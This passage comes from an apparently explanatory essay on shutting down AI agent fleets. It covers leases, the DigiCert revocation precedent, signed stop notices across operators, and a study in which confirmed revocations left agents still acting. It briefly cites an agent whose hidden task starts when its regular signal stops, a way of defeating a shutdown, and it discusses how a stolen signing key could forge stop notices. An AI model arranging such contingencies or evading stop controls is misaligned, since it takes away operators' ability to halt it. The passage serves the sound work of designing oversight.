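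This avoids a central renewal service, but it depends on each parent delivering its heartbeats. If the network between a parent and its children fails, the children stop as if the operator had shut the parent down. A grace period reduces these accidental stops but slows every deliberate one. If an attacker steals the key that signs the heartbeats, the operator still has to send a message to every service.

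If an agent loses its lease, nobody has a chance to prepare for the stop. *Safe AI Evaluation* discusses an agent that sends a regular signal and another task that starts when the signal disappears. The operator must disable that task before stopping the agent. If a lease runs out unexpectedly, the agent could stop before the operator has disabled the task, and the task would start.

### What DigiCert's mass revocation showed

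Web certificates are a large-scale precedent for leases. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real website, and it expires after a set time. The certificate authority that issued it can revoke it early, but the news takes time to reach other computers. The certificate authority DigiCert (2024) expected its public lists and status servers to take up to four hours to show a mass revocation on August 3, 2024. This delay matters much less for a short-lived certificate, which soon expires anyway. Industry rules exempt such certificates from the usual duty to revoke a faulty one within 24 hours.

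DigiCert revoked the certificates because it had left out an underscore in some of its checks. Before issuing a certificate, the company checks that the customer controls the web address, sometimes by asking the customer to publish a random code. One version of this check required an underscore before the code so that it could never match a real address, and DigiCert had omitted the underscore in about 0.4% of the relevant checks (DigiCert, 2024). The company considered the chance of an accidental match practically negligible, but the rules allowed no exceptions, so on July 29 it gave customers 24 hours to replace their certificates.

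Many customers could not replace their certificates in time. Rowley (2024), writing for DigiCert, reports that some customers mistook the warning email for phishing and that most had not automated their replacements. One customer obtained a court order against the revocation. DigiCert (2024) acknowledged in a July 30 notice that some critical infrastructure operators could not meet the deadline without serious interruptions. It extended the deadline to 120 hours.

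The company first tried to reserve the extra time for customers in exceptional circumstances. It had no list of them because it had not planned to allow any delays. So many customers claimed to be exceptional that reviewing their claims overwhelmed its staff. The company then let almost everyone wait until August 3, when it revoked the last of the 83,267 certificates.

DigiCert was probably right to delay the revocations. One participant in the public discussion thought it should have revoked everything immediately, without warning anyone. That would have met the deadline but interrupted important services to remove a negligible risk. The rule was too rigid because it set one deadline for every fault of this kind, however dangerous.

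Operators of agents can avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance which agents need a replacement before they stop. Short leases would also help, because nobody can renew a permission by hand every five minutes, so customers would have to automate renewal from the start. However, Rowley notes that some customers with automation still could not replace their certificates within a day.

### Stop notices across operators

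Sometimes the dangerous agents belong to many companies, perhaps because they all use the same faulty model, and no single operator can halt them all. The model's developer or a regulator could publish a signed stop notice naming the affected model and the recommended action. Each operator would fetch the notice, verify the signature, decide whether it applied, and halt its own agents in whatever stages it had tested.

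This limits the damage from a faulty notice, because no single message directly halts every fleet. Operators that respond early can also warn the others if something goes wrong. But it adds delay. An operator that checks for notices every five minutes learns of a new one after two and a half minutes on average. If its staff then need 20 minutes to decide and the halt takes one minute, the agents keep running for an average of 23.5 minutes after the notice is issued.

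The publisher could push the notice to operators instead of waiting for them to fetch it. In this example, that would save about two and a half minutes, but the decision would still take 20 minutes. Operators could save much more time by agreeing to pause automatically on the most serious kind of notice and then deciding whether to terminate or resume.

Automatic pauses would make the publisher's signing key extremely valuable to attackers, who already target safety systems. Perez describes Triton, malware that investigators found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. It was designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Requiring signatures from two separate organizations would make a notice harder to forge, but would also slow down a genuine one.

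The publisher can't treat an operator's receipt of the notice as proof that its agents have stopped. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, sent signed revocations to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. Both receivers stored the message and confirmed it, so the sender saw no failure, but the researchers had blocked one receiver from passing it on. In each of 30 repetitions, 112 of 225 attempted actions still took effect. The researchers had assigned those 112 actions to the cut-off gateways, so the result doesn't show how common such failures are.

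The team also tried this with agents that could choose their next action. With normal delivery, the gateways refused all 31 calls the agents made after the revocation. When the message reached only some gateways, the agents made another 344 calls and changed files or databases 145 times. Liu and colleagues would therefore call a revocation complete only when every known gateway confirms that it is enforcing the block and a separate check finds that no forbidden action took effect during a set period.

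Work that passes between companies is harder to account for. One company's queue may be empty because it has just sent a task to another company that hasn't recorded it yet. Zhu and Wang propose matching every task sent with a task received. Their system reports whether the work has stopped, is still running, or can't be determined from the evidence, and it never treats a missing reply as success. In their small set of tests, an action that an agent had already scheduled still took effect after a cancellation. Adding a block at the service that carried out the action prevented this.

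| Design | How quickly agents stop | What the operator can test beforehand | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal message with regular drills | Within seconds | Delivery, signature and stop code, on small groups of every type | A combination nobody tried; faults that appear only when the whole fleet stops |
| Three short waves | Within 60 seconds in the example | The same, plus a check for crashes and ignored signals after the first wave | Harm continues between waves; slower faults go unnoticed |
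| Pause, then terminate in stages | Seconds to pause, hours to terminate | The pause in drills; termination on one group before the next | Actions that bypass the gateway; agents that were keeping something under control |
| Narrow stop | Within seconds, once the operator knows which agents to stop | Whether each group contains the right agents | Incomplete records leave some agents running or stop the wrong ones |
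| Local limits | As soon as an agent reaches the limit | Each limit, on test agents | One action does all the harm; many agents reach the same limit together |
| Leases | Within about 40 seconds or five minutes in the examples | Expiry, renewal and recovery, on small groups | A long failure of the renewal service stops everyone |
| Stop notices across operators | Usually minutes or longer, depending on each operator's decision | Each operator's own halt, and the path from notice to gateway | Operators decide slowly; a receiver confirms the notice but doesn't pass it on |
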